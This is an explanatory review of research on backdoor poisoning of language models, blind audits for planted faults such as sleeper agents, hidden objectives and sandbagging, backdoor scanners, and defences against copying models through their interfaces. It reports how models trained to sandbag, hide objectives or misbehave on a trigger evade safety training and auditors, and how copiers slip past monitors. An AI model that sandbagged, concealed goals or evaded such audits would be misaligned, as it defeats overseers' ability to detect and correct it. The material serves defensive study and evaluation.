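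They conclude that a poisoned model can outperform the clean one and so tempt people to adopt it. The comparison is a little unfair, because the clean model did not get the extra training. The larger model also recovered less. On a test of fixing real software faults, its score fell from 54.3 per cent before the poisoning to 47.3 per cent at the end, mostly because it ran out of time more often. A careful user might notice the drop but would probably blame clumsy fine-tuning.

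How often the backdoor worked also depended on the program that connects the model to the user's computer. With the program used to produce the training examples, the attack worked in 97 per cent of trials for the smaller model and 91 per cent for the larger. The rates fell to 74 and 77 per cent with a second program, and to 37 and 63 per cent with a third. Someone who publishes a poisoned model can't choose which program its users will run, so the attack may work less often in practice than in the laboratory.

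### When clean training removes a backdoor

In Hu and colleagues' experiment, clean post-training did not remove the effects of earlier poisoning. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues reported what looks like the opposite result in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (June 2026).

Researchers fine-tuned four models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights on 24,500 examples, of which 4,500 taught the models to refuse harmful requests. Poisoning 90 of these refusals, or 2 per cent, was enough to make the models give harmful answers to more than 90 per cent of harmful questions containing the trigger. The researchers judged the answers by hand. Further training on clean preference data cut the rate to near zero in every model.

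A likely reason for the difference is what the clean data covered. Both teams took their preference data from the same public collection, which compares more and less harmful answers. Sanderson and colleagues' backdoor made models answer harmful questions, so the clean data taught directly against it. Hu and colleagues' backdoor made agents run a bad command during routine computer work, and comparisons of answers to harmful questions have little bearing on that. Other experiments fit this explanation:

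| Experiment | Behaviour of the backdoor | Clean training afterwards | Success before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanderson and colleagues | Answers harmful questions | Preferences about harmful questions | Above 90% → near 0% |
| Souly and colleagues, 6.9-billion-weight model | Switches to German | Examples of answering German questions in English | High → near 0% |
| Hu and colleagues, 4-billion-weight model | Runs a harmful command | Preferences about harmful questions, then practice on command tasks | 92.0% → 92.7% (one hit in 32) |
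| Syros and colleagues, smaller model | Takes a harmful action | Practice on coding tasks | 94.8% → 96.2% |

In the last two rows, the agents could do well in training while keeping the backdoor, because the trigger never appeared and so they were never penalized for the harmful action. If this explanation is right, clean training mostly protects against harms the developer has already thought of.

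Souly and colleagues poisoned an 8-billion-parameter model early in fine-tuning, then trained it on up to 100,000 harmless examples. Although these examples had nothing to do with the backdoor, its success rate fell to nearly zero. Hubinger and colleagues reported in 2024 that backdoors in larger models were more likely to survive safety training. The amount of clean training, the size of the model and how the backdoor was inserted probably all matter, but no experiment has varied them together.

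Sanderson and colleagues also argue that clean preference training only switches a backdoor off, based on experiments in which they poisoned the preference data as well. When a second model scored the answers during preference training, poisoning only the fine-tuning data or only the preference data (up to 5 per cent of the pairs) had almost no effect, but poisoning both produced a working backdoor in every model except the smallest. In a simpler form of preference training without a scoring model, the two kinds of poison added to each other's effect.

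They call this the "single-attacker illusion". A company that tests each stage separately may conclude that every stage is safe when the combination is not. This warning is particularly useful if different contractors supply the data for each stage, since one attacker could work for both.

The evidence that the backdoor was merely switched off is weaker. These experiments poisoned the preference data from the start, so the models never went through the clean training that was supposed to leave the backdoor dormant. Sanderson and colleagues did run one experiment with a clean stage of preference training between the poisoned fine-tuning and a later poisoned stage, but the later poison failed to revive the backdoor. For that model at least, the clean stage seems to have removed the backdoor.

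### Frontier scale

All the poisoned models in these experiments are small by current standards. The largest that Souly and colleagues trained from scratch had 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens. The example size used for Wren is 520 billion weights and 11 trillion tokens. A model of that size would have about 40 times as many weights and training tokens as Souly and colleagues' largest, and 130 times as many weights as the largest model in Hu and colleagues' study.

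Hu and colleagues expect models of that size to be at least as vulnerable, because attack success was still rising at the largest size they tested. The worry is reasonable, but the evidence for the forecast is weak, since their three sizes span a factor of about seven and the trend disappears in the few runs where the clean data also grew. Souly and colleagues have better grounds for expecting a small number of documents to remain enough, since their result held over a 22-fold range of both model size and training data. But they showed this for attacks that make models output gibberish, and without realistic post-training.

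Large developers now use far more trial-and-error training in post-training than the 200 short tasks in Hu and colleagues' pipeline, and these experiments did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining would survive it. Many developers also add a middle stage that gives extra weight to high-quality text, which neither pretraining study included. The additional clean training may weaken a backdoor, but any poison in the high-quality text would carry more weight.

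Hu and colleagues also did not test how much poison a developer's filters would stop. They added their documents directly to a dataset that others had already cleaned, so they measured only the effect of poison once it is in the data. The only behavior they tested was a fixed command. They are especially worried about a coding agent that adds a different subtle flaw to each program it edits, but it is still unknown whether poisoning pretraining data can produce that behavior.

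A full test at frontier scale would use up an entire training run and leave the company with a model it couldn't sell. Souly and colleagues resumed training their 6.9-billion-weight model from a copy saved halfway through, poisoned the next few hundred steps and got results that matched their runs from scratch, which took much more compute. A large developer has saved copies of its own models and could do the same instead of a full test, using a harmless behaviour such as switching languages, then put the result through its real post-training to see how much of the behaviour survives.

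## Tests of whether planted backdoors can be found

Poisoning experiments show how an attacker might get a backdoor into a model. To test whether a defender would notice, researchers have a red team plant faults in some models and leave others clean. A blue team then has to decide which models are faulty, without being told what the fault is. A fair score counts both misses (tampered models that the blue team passes) and false alarms (clean models that it flags), because a team scored only on misses could get full marks by flagging every model.

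The blue team must not know which fault was planted, because a detector can easily learn features specific to the examples used to develop it. Suppose someone develops a detector using 500 clean image classifiers and 500 with a backdoor triggered by a small coloured patch. The detector may learn to recognise the effects of coloured patches, or some accidental difference in how the two groups were trained. It will then do well on another thousand models from the same source, but may miss a backdoor triggered by a change in lighting.

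### TrojAI

The largest exercise of this kind was TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme that began in 2020. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) report in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* that the test teams built 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. The first rounds used image classifiers. Later rounds added models for text analysis and object detection, game-playing agents, malware detectors and finally language models with up to 9 billion weights.

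The competing research teams submitted software, and NIST ran it against hidden models using machines with no internet connection, so that no team could examine the test models by hand. Each round normally had a public set of labelled models for developing detectors and a hidden test set that teams could submit to roughly every 12 hours. Many rounds also had a second hidden set, which showed whether teams had tuned their software to the first.

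Two approaches came to dominate. *Weight analysis* computes statistics from a model's weights and compares them with those of known clean and tampered models. *Trigger inversion* searches for a small change to the input that reliably produces a suspicious output. It needs much more computing power, but Reese and colleagues consider it arguably more successful, especially on larger models.

The programme's main measure became the AUC, which is the chance that a detector gives a higher suspicion score to a random tampered model than to a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. These are the best published scores for trigger inversion in a selection of rounds:

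| Round | Task of the models | Public training models | Hidden test models | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Classifying images | 1,000 | 100 | 0.91 |
| March 2021 | Judging the sentiment of text | 1,656 | 504 | 0.95 |
| January 2022 | Three text tasks | 210 | 420 | 0.92 |
| February 2023 | Detecting objects in images | 121 | 185 | 0.93 |
| November 2023 | Detecting Android malware | 120 | 120 | 0.99 |
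| February 2024 | Detecting malicious network traffic | 48 | 48 | 0.71 |
| April 2024 | Generating text (language models) | 12 | 12 | 1.00 |

The scores stayed high even though the organisers made the rounds harder and released fewer training models, which is an achievement. But the perfect score on language models comes from only 12 test models. If six of them were clean, a detector that flagged none of those six could still have an actual false alarm rate as high as 39 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence).

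A follow-up test of that round gave more worrying results for weaker backdoors. The official test set included poisoned language models only if they responded to each of their triggers more than 95 per cent of the time. The test teams had also trained models whose backdoors worked less often, and they later used 12 of these to test four detectors that had scored perfectly on the strong backdoors. Performance varied widely, and in the worst case it fell to roughly the level of guessing. Detection held up much better in the same experiment on question-answering models, where the median fall in AUC was less than 0.05. So a detector that scores perfectly on strong backdoors can still fail on weak ones, although weak ones aren't always harder to find.

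Backdoor detectors also generalised poorly between rounds. One simple detector that classified models by their weights scored 0.99 on image classifiers from September 2022 but between 0.51 and 0.56, depending on its settings, on object-detection models from February 2023. When the test teams ran detectors from each of three early image rounds on models from the other two, some that had done well in their own round did poorly. At least one team's entries, however, generalised better with each round. Detectors were also very sensitive to ordinary details of training, such as the learning rate.

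Some false alarms arose because clean models can learn shortcuts from their training data, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker can exploit these shortcuts, which Reese and colleagues call "natural trojans", in much the same way as a planted trigger. Flagging such a model counts as an error under the test's rules, although the detector may have found a weakness that the owner would want to fix.

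In its last year the programme also tested ways of removing backdoors. The score, called fidelity, multiplies the proportional fall in the attack's success by the share of the model's ability that remains:

fidelity = (attack success before − attack success after) ÷ attack success before × (ability after ÷ ability before)

One entry reached at least 0.94 on image classifiers. In a published snapshot of the results for language models, the best entry scored 0.52. Software that changed nothing would have scored nearly as much, about 0.43, because the first factor is set at 1 for clean models and the averages imply that 9 of the 21 test models were clean. After the best entry's repairs, the attacks still worked 66 per cent of the time on average.

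Reese and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet be certain of having removed a backdoor, and that large language models make traditional detection methods obsolete. The first conclusion follows from their results, but the second is a forecast about models much larger than any they tested. The perfect scores in the only language model detection round they report in detail seem to count against that forecast. It may still be right, because triggers in text can include topics and the course of a conversation, and no search can try them all. They recommend combining several detectors with checks on where models came from and monitoring during use. Combinations of detectors from different teams outperformed combinations from a single team.

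### Sleeper agents

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) tested whether safety training can remove a backdoor that has not been detected. The researchers trained language models to behave well until a cue, such as a particular date, appeared in the prompt, and then to write insecure code or hostile replies. As Reese and colleagues recount, the behaviour could survive further training on good examples, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. Adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so it stopped misbehaving in tests but still had the backdoor. Backdoors also lasted longer in larger models and in models trained to reason about deceiving their trainers.

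Sanderson and colleagues found that some backdoors do not survive clean training, but *Sleeper Agents* shows that good behaviour after safety training is weak evidence that a model has no backdoor.

The same models were easy to detect with a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that reads the numbers a model computes while it processes a prompt. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites work in which probes predicted, with an AUC above 0.99, that a sleeper agent was about to misbehave, even when the researchers built the probes from generic examples that did not contain the trigger. This result may depend on how Hubinger and colleagues made the models.

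A backdoor in Gaperon, a family of English and French language models, gave a different result. The developers planted harmless triggers during pretraining that make a model switch languages. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) found that probes for language still classified a triggered prompt as English deep into the network, although the model then answered in French. A defender who looked for early signs of French would have missed the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found internal features that respond to Gaperon's triggers, but its researchers already knew the triggers.

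### Blind audits

In 2025, Marks and colleagues gave four human teams a language model with a hidden objective and asked them to work out what was wrong with it. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes the original model as trained to exploit biases in reward models, which score answers during post-training, while concealing that it did so. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data all found the objective. The fourth team could only send queries to the model and failed to find it.

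Auditors plausibly need inside access, but the evidence is weak because only one team had restricted access. The exercise also had no clean models built to test for false alarms, as Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) note in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*.

Taylor and colleagues, mostly from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests AI models, included such models in their own game. The game was about *sandbagging*, in which a model hides its abilities during a test. The red team trained models to do badly unless a password was present, which is a backdoor in reverse. In the final game, the blue team received two sandbagging models and three clean ones. The clean models had odd but harmless habits, such as using too many double negatives, to trick the blue team into mistaking them for sandbagging models.

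The blue team first had 160 person-hours to study transcripts, try different prompts and probe the models' internal activity. It judged one of the five models correctly, missing a sandbagger and accusing all three clean models. It then had another 80 hours and permission to train the models. It got two out of five right, the same score it would have got by accusing every model.

Training on a single correct worked example restored the full ability of every sandbagging model, but it sometimes improved clean models too, so improvement was not reliable proof of sandbagging. A developer who only wants the model's full performance can use this remedy without determining whether the model was sandbagging. Theoretical work on removing backdoors without detecting them uses the same idea, but this remedy requires knowing which ability to restore. Taylor and colleagues rightly decline to estimate general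 error rates, because the study had one blue team and only ten models, including those in a practice game.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, replaced the human auditors with an AI agent to run many more trials. They trained 56 versions of one language model, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and not to confess to it. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses per investigation and succeeded if any was right.

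With an ordinary chat interface, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of trials. The best tool, which used a second AI model to write many varied passages for the suspect model to continue, raised this to 58.0 per cent. Tools that read or altered the model's internal activity helped less. The human teams with inside access did succeed, but they also had the training data. The AI agent sometimes failed to use its tools or could not tell useful output from noise, so the results depend as much on the agent's skill as on the tools.

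Results depended heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. When they had trained a model on documents describing the behaviour and used the weaker of two methods to stop the model revealing it, the best tool succeeded 86.6 per cent of the time. When they had instead trained the model on example conversations and used the stronger method, the tool's advantage largely disappeared. *AuditBench* also does not penalise false alarms, because every model has something to find and nine wrong guesses do not lower an auditor's score. An auditor that did well on it might therefore be unable to tell whether a model has a hidden behaviour at all.

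Query-only audits can also miss narrower faults, as *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) found with models trained to favour a particular party.

### Microsoft's scanner

Auditing a model takes hours of work, so audits can't cover the enormous number of models people download. In February 2026 Microsoft announced a scanner intended to work at that scale. According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), it relies on three regularities. Models with backdoors tend to reveal fragments of the data used to plant the backdoors. A trigger changes which parts of a prompt the model gives weight to and makes the model's output less random. An approximate version of a trigger often works too, so the scanner doesn't have to find the exact one.

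The scanner extracts memorised text from a model, picks out suspicious fragments and ranks them as possible triggers. It needs no further training of the model and no knowledge of what the backdoor does. Microsoft tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights.

The *Compositional Threat Analysis* paper reports that, for backdoors that always produce the same output, the scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models (88 per cent) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. In a harder test with six models that wrote insecure code, it reconstructed a working trigger for most but not all of them.

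Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner needs the model's files, works best on backdoors that produce a fixed output, and may miss some kinds of backdoor. It recommends using the scanner as one defence among several. An outside paper, *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), tested one of the scanner's premises, that a model will leak its poisoning data, using a backdoor that responds to obsessive interest in a fictional franchise. Only one of the 512 passages that the model generated without a prompt was related to the backdoor. The experiment did not test the complete scanner, and its trigger was a theme instead of a fixed phrase, but the result suggests that the scanner's success rate on fixed triggers won't carry over to looser ones.

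### What an alarm means

Even an accurate scanner will produce mostly false alarms if tampering is rare. Suppose that 1 model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and that a scanner catches 90 per cent of these and wrongly flags 1 per cent of clean models. For 100,000 models, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampered | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
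| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 alarms are real, or about 8 per cent, so a website that publicly accused the developer of every flagged model would be wrong about eleven times out of twelve. The scanner is still useful, because it narrows the search from 100,000 models to about 1,100, and a model that passes has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of having been tampered with.

The share of models that are tampered with matters as much as the scanner. If an investigator has reason to think that 1 in 10 of a group of models is tampered with, the same scanner's alarms are right 91 per cent of the time. If a second scanner had the same accuracy and its errors were independent of the first one's, about 89 per cent of the models that both flagged would be tampered with, even at the original rate of 1 in 1,000. Natural trojans make that independence doubtful, since the same unusual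 but untampered model could set off both scanners.

A false alarm rate of 1 per cent is also hard to establish. Microsoft's result of no false alarms in 13 clean models is consistent with a true rate of up to about 21 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence). At that rate, if 1 model in 1,000 had a backdoor, fewer than 1 alarm in 200 would be real. To show that the rate is below 1 per cent, a tester would need to test about 300 clean models without a false alarm. An AUC doesn't show the false alarm rate either, because it measures how well a detector ranks models, not how many clean ones it flags at a given setting.

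### Screening the training data

A developer who controls the training data can look for poison before it gets into a model. False alarms do much less harm at this stage. If Wren's 11 trillion tokens came in documents of 1,680 tokens each, there would be about 6.5 billion documents. A filter with a 1 per cent false alarm rate would discard 65 million good ones, a loss the company would hardly notice. Failing to catch poison is the greater danger, since a few hundred poisoned documents may be enough to plant a backdoor.

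The evidence on how well filters catch deliberate poison is much weaker than the evidence on scanning models. TrojAI mostly left out data filtering because its organisers wanted tools for people who receive a finished model and never see the training data. The studies that Reese and colleagues review are discouraging. Researchers showed in 2018 that they could poison an image dataset without any single example looking suspicious. More recently, *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?* reported that altering as little as 0.5 per cent of the preference data in post-training could cause harmful behaviour, and that simple filters for unusual data failed to prevent it.

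Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed in October 2026 that data which had passed safety screening for harmful content could still make a model misaligned.

Neither result rules out better filters, which might look at groups of documents or at each document's source. But a test of such a filter would need the same blind design as the tests of models, with poison the filter's developers had never seen.

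### Planted faults and real ones

All these results come from faults that researchers planted, and a real attacker's might be quite different. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors are provably undetectable, at least to a tester who can only send queries. None of the exercises described here included a backdoor of this kind.

A detector's score also depends partly on the red team's ordinary training choices. In TrojAI's language models, linear probes detected backdoors with an average best AUC of 0.998 when the unwanted response came straight after the trigger in training, but 0.865 when it could come anywhere later. The position of the response affected detection more than how often the finished backdoor worked. *AuditBench* found a similar dependence on training method.

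Test organisers tend to choose backdoors that work nearly every time, because they need to be sure that the fault is there. An attacker may not need that reliability. Hu and colleagues argued that one success in many attempts could be enough when an agent is poisoned, and TrojAI's follow-up shows that detectors can fail on backdoors that work only some of the time.

Some planted faults may be harder to find than real ones. Taylor and colleagues point out that their red team trained sandbagging directly into the models, as a malicious developer could, and that a model that came to sandbag by accident might reveal this in its reasoning. The researchers in the language-switching study chose a harmless backdoor partly because training a model to do something harmful in response to a trigger can make it behave worse in other situations. An attacker planting a harmful backdoor would face the same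 problem, and a defender might notice the side effects.

Other exercises give the defender more help than real life would. In *Differential Auditing for Undesired Behavior*, the blue team had to identify which of two nearly identical image networks had been tampered with. One family of methods was right every time, but with hints from the red team. Someone who downloads a model seldom has an untampered copy to compare it with, and never gets hints from the attacker. Anthropic has run a preliminary blind audit using three models trained to sabotage its work openly, with no training in concealment. Failing to detect such models would be alarming, but detecting them would be little evidence that an audit could catch a careful attacker's model.

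A more realistic test would use several independent red teams that plant faults at different stages of training, including faults that rarely work. It would contain far more clean models than tampered ones, and some of the clean models would have oddities that nobody planted. Both sides would also need to adapt over repeated rounds, as in the programme that the research organisation Forethought has proposed. TrojAI already has much of what such a test needs, but most of its models were small enough to train by the hundred. Its April 2024 round had only 24 language models and a later one had 147, and building several hundred at the size people now use would cost far more.

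## Experiments on copying a model through its public interface

In a typical extraction experiment, researchers act as customers who can only send queries to a model. They use the replies to build a copy and then measure how good the copy is.

### From recovering weights to copying abilities

In 2016 several companies let customers train simple models online and charge others for predictions. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) trained models in their own accounts at Amazon and BigML, then copied them using only queries. Copying a digit-recognition model at Amazon took 650 queries and 70 seconds, and copying a decision tree at BigML took 4,013 queries and about 35 minutes. Both copies agreed with the originals on every input tested.

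Copying was this easy because the services reported how confident they were in each prediction. In logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no predictions, the confidence for an input x is

confidence = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w·x + β))

where w holds one weight for each of the input's d features and β is a constant. Each reply gives one equation, so d + 1 replies are usually enough to find all d + 1 unknowns. Hiding the confidence values raised the cost by up to 100 times for some models, but Tramèr's team could still match more than 99 per cent of possible inputs.

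BigML disputed the danger of model copying in *Hype or Reality?* (atakancetinsoy, 2016). It had no customers who charged for predictions, and said it could easily detect and slow down systematic querying. The post also called any available model a "data labeling API", because people can use its answers to train another model, as in distillation.

Language models have far too many weights to recover by solving a few equations, but in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) extracted the final layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, with the company's permission and for under $20. This layer turns a fairly short list of internal numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Because the list is shorter than the vocabulary, the scores follow a pattern that reveals the layer's size and, up to an unknown transformation, its weights.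 For two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the team found the layer's size and estimated that extracting the whole layer would cost $2,000 to $8,000.

In LLaMA 65B, an open model that Carlini and colleagues used to check the method, the final layer has 8,192 × 32,000 weights, or about 262 million, which is only 0.4 per cent of the total. They saw no obvious way to extract the next layer.

Google and OpenAI changed their interfaces before the paper came out. The attack cost least when a customer could both adjust the chances of particular tokens and see the resulting probabilities. According to a blog post of the same name by Carlini and colleagues, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), the two companies limited queries that used both features, which made the attack much more expensive but not impossible. Interfaces that report probabilities still reveal small facts about a model.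 For example, in *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues worked out which number format a model uses from 20 probabilities in a single reply.

Distillation aims instead to copy a model's abilities, and the copy need not give the same answers as the original. Carlini's team wrote in their 2024 post that people had generally considered this no cheaper than training one's own model. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) suggests that this view no longer holds, as it accuses three companies of collecting 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts.

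### Monitoring queries

*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, a benchmark from October 2026, covers ten defences. They monitor queries, alter answers, hide marks in answers, or check whether a suspected copy was derived from the model. In the defence tests, the copied model (the teacher) had 72 billion weights and the copy (the student) had 7 billion. The copier sent 1,000 queries and received only text in reply.

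Since a copier's individual queries usually look normal, *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) treats extraction as a traffic problem, in which weak evidence builds up over many requests. The benchmark included this detector, called MMD, and two older ones. Each judged queries in batches of 50:

| Monitor | Flagged when the copier used questions from a fixed pool | Flagged when the copier generated questions from templates and follow-ups | Honest batches flagged |
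|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 4 |
| PRADA | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 1 of 4 |
| SEAT | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 4 |

Real chatbot users had written 80 per cent of the questions in the fixed pool, so it's not surprising that the monitors missed them. The false alarm figures are almost useless because only four honest batches were tested. The monitors raised no false alarms on those, but the true rate could still be as high as 53 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence), and a company with millions of customers would need a rate far below 1 per cent.

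The benchmark also gave the monitors all of the copier's queries in one stream. The campaign Anthropic reported averaged only about 670 exchanges per account. To catch a copier like that, a provider probably has to work out which accounts belong together, and none of these monitors does this.

### Changing the answers

*DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) tested nine ways of altering a model's answers before customers receive them. A teacher model with 14 billion weights answered 10,000 prompts about mathematics, programming and general subjects. Jiang then trained a student model with 7 billion weights on each altered set of answers. The last column shows how much each change damaged the service.

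| Change to the answers | Student's maths score | Student's programming score | Student's conversation score (out of 10) | Relative fall in the teacher's own maths score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 8.20 | None |
| Heaviest rewording | 69.4% | 90.2% | 8.41 | 8% |
| Wrong answers to 30% of prompts | 66.6% | 93.9% | 7.63 | 24% |
| Cut off after 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 8.10 | 13% |
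| Reasoning removed | 31.4% | 93.9% | 7.74 | 84% |

Removing the reasoning was the only defence that hurt the student much, and it did so only in mathematics. It also cut the teacher's maths score from 78.4 to 12.6 per cent, so Jiang concludes that the defence harms customers as much as copiers.

That fall is odd, because the filter was supposed to delete only the working from a finished reply, so a correct final answer should have stayed correct. Perhaps the filter often deleted the answer too, or left it in a form that the marking program couldn't read. If the same thing happened in the training data, the student learned from many broken answers, and the measured benefit and drawback of withholding the reasoning are both too large.

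The results table also lacks the student's scores before it saw any of the teacher's answers. The student was already a capable assistant, and Jiang says only that its maths score had been substantially higher than 31.4 per cent. If it started near 67.8 per cent, it had gained almost nothing from the teacher, so the defences had almost nothing to prevent.

The October benchmark has the same gap. It tested three defences of this kind against three copying methods. The largest fall in the student's average score over six tests was 3.5 percentage points, from 63.3 to 59.8 per cent, and in two of the nine combinations the student did slightly better with the defence. But in a related experiment using the simplest copying method, a student with 8 billion weights averaged 60.7 per cent after 100 queries, 61.1 after 1,000 and 60.5 after 10,000. A student can't learn much from 100 answers, so it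 probably had most of the measured ability before the copying began.

That experiment shows that one student model can outperform another on tests while resembling the teacher less. One method produced a student that averaged 61.1 per cent on the tests but scored only 0.07 for similarity to the teacher's answers, on a scale where 1 means a perfect match. Another student averaged 59.1 per cent and scored 0.35 for similarity.

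A provider can also show customers a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text, as OpenAI and Anthropic do for some models. According to *The Distillation Game* (2026), a student model learns less from summaries than from full reasoning, but summaries still help it considerably. Hiding the reasoning also gives copiers a motive to extract it, as OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes.

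### Stating what the copier can do

Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, argue that a claim about a defence means little unless it specifies the copier. They propose stating three things:

- The query budget, Q, is the total number of queries the copier can send.
- The data budget, D, is the number of different prompts the copier has.
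- The interface profile, P, describes what customers can send, what the provider does to the reply and what it returns.

Earlier studies usually set Q equal to D without discussing it. Libon and colleagues separate them because good prompts are expensive to write, while the cost of sending more queries depends on prices and account limits. They treat everything the copier does on its own computers as free, since the provider can't control it. This assumption is reasonable for judging a defence, although training a student of frontier size is not free.

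Their case study uses antidistillation sampling, a defence that nudges the teacher towards words likely to make a student worse. They kept the original test's setup of 5,231 school maths problems, a teacher with 7 billion weights and a student with 3 billion. They considered only settings at which the teacher still solved at least 70 per cent of the problems. They then varied the query budget and compared two interface profiles that differed in one input-side feature.

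Under the original assumptions, the defence reduced the student's accuracy by about 40 per cent and the teacher's by 20 per cent. With a larger query budget and the same interface, the student lost only a few per cent of its accuracy at the defence's weaker settings. With both the larger budget and the extra feature, the student did almost as well at every setting as it would have without the defence.

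Libon and colleagues suggest setting the query budget at least as high as the number of queries an honest customer would need. A defence that makes answers less reliable forces customers to send more queries, and a provider can hardly assume that a copier will send fewer than they do. Libon and colleagues also recommend matching the interface profile to the real product and repeating the test whenever the product changes.

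The case study shows that a provider shouldn't rely on the published figure for this defence. It covers only one defence, one kind of problem and one small student, so it can't show that every defence of this type fails. The defence may also make the output worse for customers than the teacher's accuracy suggests. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) gives an example in which antidistillation sampling left the final answer correct but filled the reasoning with mixed languages and broken fragments.

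Other researchers have also criticised these tests for using weak copiers. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that tests usually end right after distillation, and that a defence can look much worse if the copier keeps training the student. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) proposes a defence based on changes of style and includes tests against copiers who adapt to it.

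### Sharing random numbers between accounts

*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence that doesn't make any individual answer worse. A language model chooses its words partly at random, and a provider normally uses fresh random numbers for every reply. Under this scheme, the provider secretly sorts questions into groups by meaning and counts each account's questions in each group. Every account's first question in a group gets the same random numbers, every account's second question gets another shared set, and so on.

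Someone with one account notices no difference, because each answer is still drawn with the same probabilities and is independent of that person's other answers. But a copier who spreads similar questions over 50 accounts tends to get 50 similar answers, and a student model learns much less from these than from 50 varied ones.

The theory concerns the gap between a student's error on its training data and its error on new data. With K accounts sending T queries each, the usual upper bound on this gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√(KT). If the copier's questions fall into N groups, the main term under the defence shrinks only as 1/√(NT). The defence therefore increases this term by a factor of about

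√(K ÷ N)

The factor is large only if the copier uses many more accounts than there are groups of questions. With 24,000 accounts, it would be about 15 for 100 groups and 1.1 for 20,000 groups, which is hardly any protection. The proof also assumes that similar questions answered with the same random numbers get similar answers.

In the language experiments, a teacher with 397 billion weights trained students with 7 or 8 billion:

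| Test | Student | Before copying | After copying, no defence | After copying, with defence | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | Llama | 43.6% | 73.4% | 62.7% | 64% |
| School maths | DeepSeek-Math | 23.7% | 73.2% | 60.1% | 74% |
| Competition maths | Llama | 13.5% | 28.2% | 22.5% | 61% |
| Competition maths | DeepSeek-Math | 6.2% | 32.7% | 27.6% | 81% |
| Programming | Qwen | 56.7% | 72.0% | 65.2% | 56% |

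These results are easier to interpret than those of the two benchmarks because they include the students' starting scores. The defence clearly helps, but the students still made more than half the gains they would have made without it. The test also favoured the defence, because the copier asked each question in ten different wordings. Ten unrelated questions would have fallen into more groups and produced more varied answers.

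Diao and colleagues acknowledge that the method gets weaker as copying gets broader, and that a copier who worked out the secret groups could reduce its effect. The method is also "lossless" only for one account at a time. A research group that legitimately used many accounts to study a model would get less varied answers, so Diao and colleagues suggest giving such groups separate access.

### Recognising a copy

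A provider that can't prevent copying may still want to prove that it happened. It can watermark its model's answers by giving the wording a slight statistical bias that only someone with a secret key can detect. A student model trained on enough of these answers may pick up the bias.

In some experiments, a student model trained on another model's watermarked replies has picked up the watermark. In *WoE Wrote It?* (2026), this happened with a student model with 8 billion weights trained on 40,000 replies. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) used a watermark that appears only in replies on one subject. When 50 of a student's 1,000 training examples came from that subject, the watermark turned up in 57 of 100 test replies, well above the threshold of 22. It never appeared in replies on other subjects, so an investigator has to ask about the right one. *Watermark Basins* (2026) also lists testing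 outside the copied subject among the factors that weaken an audit.

The October benchmark was less encouraging, as none of the three watermarks it tested gave a reliable signal across three copying methods. One of them, Radioactivity, gives a p-value, the probability of a signal at least this strong if there were no watermark. With one copying method, a student trained on marked answers got a seemingly conclusive p-value of about 0.00000003, but a student trained on unmarked answers got almost exactly the same value, so the test had found a watermark that wasn't there. Anyone using such a test as evidence should first try it on students that never saw marked text. *WoE Wrote It?* also recommends this, after finding slightly more false alarms than its target of 1 per cent.

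The number of training examples may explain part of the difference between the results with 40,000 replies and the benchmark's results with 1,000. It can't explain all of it, because the subject-specific mark also passed to student models trained on 1,000 examples.

A lineage test looks for signs that one model descends from another, without needing a mark in the answers. The benchmark tried one called DuFFin, which compared each suspect's answers to 508 multiple-choice questions with the teacher's. There were three copies and four control models, which makes 12 pairs of a copy and a control. The copy resembled the teacher more in only two:

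2 ÷ 12 = 0.167

Guessing would give 0.5 on average. With so few models, a random ranking would do this badly or worse about 11 per cent of the time, so the result doesn't show that the test works or that it is worse than guessing.

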